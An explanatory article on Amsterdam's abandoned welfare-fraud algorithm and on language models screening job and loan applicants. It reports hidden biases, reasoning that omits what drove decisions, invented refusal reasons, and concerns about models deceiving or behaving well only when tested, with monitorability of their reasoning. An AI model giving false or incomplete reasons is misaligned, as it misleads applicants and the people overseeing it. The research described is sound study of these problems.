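In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, saying "Niente, zero, nada." The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use.

The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to councillors, describes how the city tries to prevent bias without the model. A person makes every decision, a second person checks it, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. These precautions are reasonable, but none would reveal whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more often than men, a bias the city found by comparing caseworkers' flags with the results of investigations.

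The city council abolished the Participation Council by repealing the regulation that had created it (City of Amsterdam, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking*, 2024). The rules for a new Advisory Council bar former members of the Participation Council from joining (City of Amsterdam, 2025). This may be unrelated to Smart Check, but it means that any future proposal will go to different people.

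Amsterdam still uses algorithms elsewhere in its social services. Since July 2025, one has identified applications that qualify for relief from municipal taxes, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. A mistake by this tool could still delay someone's relief, but it is meant to find people who should get help, not people to investigate. De Zwart had suggested going further and using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

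## Language models that screen job and loan applicants

Amsterdam's analysts could list every fact their model used because it had only 15 inputs. When an employer gives a résumé and a job description to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, any word in them can affect the answer. The model uses billions of internal numbers to turn the text into a decision, so it has no coefficient or curve for work experience that anyone could inspect.

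A language model can also give its reasons in fluent English, which none of the earlier models could do. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer and still leave out something else that influenced it, so a reader can't assume it is faithful.

### How far employers and lenders use them

Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and other hiring staff. It found that 87% of hiring managers used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. Reports differ on how often AI rejects applicants by itself. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that only 6% of managers let AI advance or reject candidates with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65%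 said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them. Some of the gap may come from simple rules, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. The surveys asked about "AI" in general, so they don't show how many employers use language models.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software, which nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

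Mortgage lenders have been more cautious. About 38% used some kind of AI in 2024 (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden in the Reasons*). A year later, many were still hesitant to rely on it for making new loans (Ivey, 2025, *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption*). Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* attributes financial institutions' caution about customer-facing AI partly to regulators and the need for explainability.

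### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether language models treat equally qualified candidates equally. They changed only the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet, and four models whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's Gemma models. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

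With short, simple prompts, the warnings seemed to work, and interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking these three models to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

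The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused them, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size.

Hiding names doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal things other than race, but Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found a similar problem with anonymised résumés in Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender.

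Newer models show smaller gaps on simpler prompts. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe the change from GPT-3.5-turbo to the later models as a reversal between generations, but the older generation is a single model. Their prompts didn't describe the company's culture or tell the models to be selective. The models in the 2025 study also looked fair under simple prompts, so we can't conclude from this result that GPT-5.4-mini would be fair in an employer's real system.

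### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o. They found none, even in settings with clear gaps between groups. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but none of its written reasoning mentioned this.

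In one pair of résumés with the same 20 years of mostly military IT work, "Tamika Williams" got an interview and "Todd Baker" did not. Claude wrote that Williams had transferable skills and deserved an interview despite some problems with the résumé's format. It cited the outdated format and the government and military background as reasons to reject Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one. A single pair could differ by chance, so the evidence of bias comes from the gap across all the résumés.

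Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences like this. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads some applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. Another program edits each application to add or remove one attribute.
3. The researchers compare the decisions on the two versions.
4. They report an attribute if it shifts decisions significantly but the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

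Tests of seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions found influences in all of them that the models did not mention. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Overall, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

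Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models' responses did. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a response could mention an attribute without acknowledging that it affected the decision, and some of Grok's loan responses described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

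Agarwal and colleagues found that some of the reasons models gave for refusing loans were plainly unfounded, and that other reasons were missing. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each. The second version kept the applicant's finances but took the neighbourhood's minority percentage and relative income from a mostly White area with a similar income level. Four small open models decided each application and picked from nine standard reasons for refusal.

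Three of the four models refused the minority-area version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original Hispanic-area applications and 34.0% of the altered White-area versions. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but the reasons it gave varied by area. When it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones. A lender that gave an applicant "Other" as the reason would probably breach the US requirement to give specific reasons.

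A model trained for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of its refusals for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matching White areas. The prompt contained no information about credit history, so about half of the refusals for each group included a made-up reason.

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. These are small models, and they lacked the credit scores a lender would have, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood. A larger model given an applicant's full file might do better. The direction of the bias isn't predictable either, since the models in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test tended to favour minority applicants.

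### How often reasoning models admit an influence

Researchers usually measure this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this kind of test to reasoning models from several families. The models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time according to one automated grader and 82.6% according to another, so the result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

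Even the lower figure is far above the zero in the hiring study. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, which a model can solve only by working through the steps. A model can judge a résumé without doing this, and either decision is easy to justify. A planted hint is also easier to recognise as an influence than a candidate's name.

A model's final answer may leave out much of what its reasoning contains. In *Lie to Me*, acknowledgments of hints appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning but in none of its answers, and two other models showed a similar pattern. An employer who kept only the explanation in the final answer would therefore lose most of the useful evidence.

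The newest models may be harder to check than earlier ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what leading developers had published up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. OpenAI's tests also suggested that the reasoning was less faithful in some situations. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, although less of it in the more powerful ones. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and those that publish some use different methods, so nobody can use these figures to rank the companies' models.

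### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Since warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. At each layer of its calculation, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The edit for race works like this:

1. Run the model on invented applications from Black and White people, record the activations at each layer, and average them for each group.
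2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the two groups.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and call the midpoint b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move the activations v for every word to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word has only two activations, that u is (0.6, 0.8), and that the group averages lie at 1 and 3 along u, so b is 2. A word with activations (4, 3) lies at 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The edit subtracts (4.8 − 2) × u, which moves the word to (2.32, 0.76), and this lies at 2 along u. Every other word also ends up at 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. Information in other directions, such as years of experience, should mostly remain.

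The researchers made the same edit for sex. In the realistic settings, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. The edit also worked when the applicant's college was the only hint of race, even though the invented applications had signalled race in other ways. The edit acts on what the model infers from such hints, which remain in a résumé after names are deleted.

The researchers could test the edit only on the four open models, because it requires access to a model's activations. The table shows the edit's side effects on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

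| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more candidates after the edit, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to that. Even if the edit closed a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more people from the disfavoured group, the average acceptance rate would rise by only 6 points, and it rose by 13.5. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judges candidates, so an employer would need to check whether it still picks good ones.

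Employers who use a commercial model over the internet can't make this edit themselves and would have to ask the developer to do it. The study covered only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and it compared the edit with prompts but not with further training.

### Does looking inside help in practice?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity keeps AI out of some uses altogether. He called it "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, where lenders have to explain their decisions. He was more concerned about safety, because a model might learn to deceive people or seek power. Testing its behaviour can't rule this out, since a deceptive model could behave well during the test. He wanted a tool like a brain scan that would reveal such problems directly, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably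 detect most model problems by 2027.

The legal duty to give applicants reasons doesn't rule out black-box models, and a language model will supply a reason whenever a lender asks for one. The greater danger may therefore be that lenders use these models and send applicants reasons that sound right but are false.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) supports research into the inner workings of models but concedes that such research has had little practical effect so far. Other researchers cite such research mostly for its ideas and seldom credit it with changing how they train or build models. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) often steer a model's behaviour better than methods based on its internals. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with both of these simpler ones. The hiring study made only the first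 of these comparisons, showing that its edit worked better than prompts.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled concepts. They first collected odd behaviour from ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict, with or without the tools, whether changes like this would alter the behaviour.

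None of the tools improved its predictions. They often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which has a strong interest in these tools succeeding, so the result is especially credible. The result matters less for hiring, where an auditor can change the name on a résumé and run the model again. Amodei's case for looking inside models depends on questions that such experiments can't answer, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

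Developers already use interpretability tools on such questions. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are safety reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic's researchers looked inside these models for thoughts the models had not written down, such as awareness of being tested or reasoning about how a grader would score them. Nobody knows the true answers, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the findings, so the findings are weak grounds for deciding whether to release a model.

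The tools have also helped to find a fixable fault. A model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and one of the tools pointed to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as one of the few public cases of such tools generating ideas for debugging a model, but they also found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. With either method, an engineer would still have to check the training data to confirm the cause.
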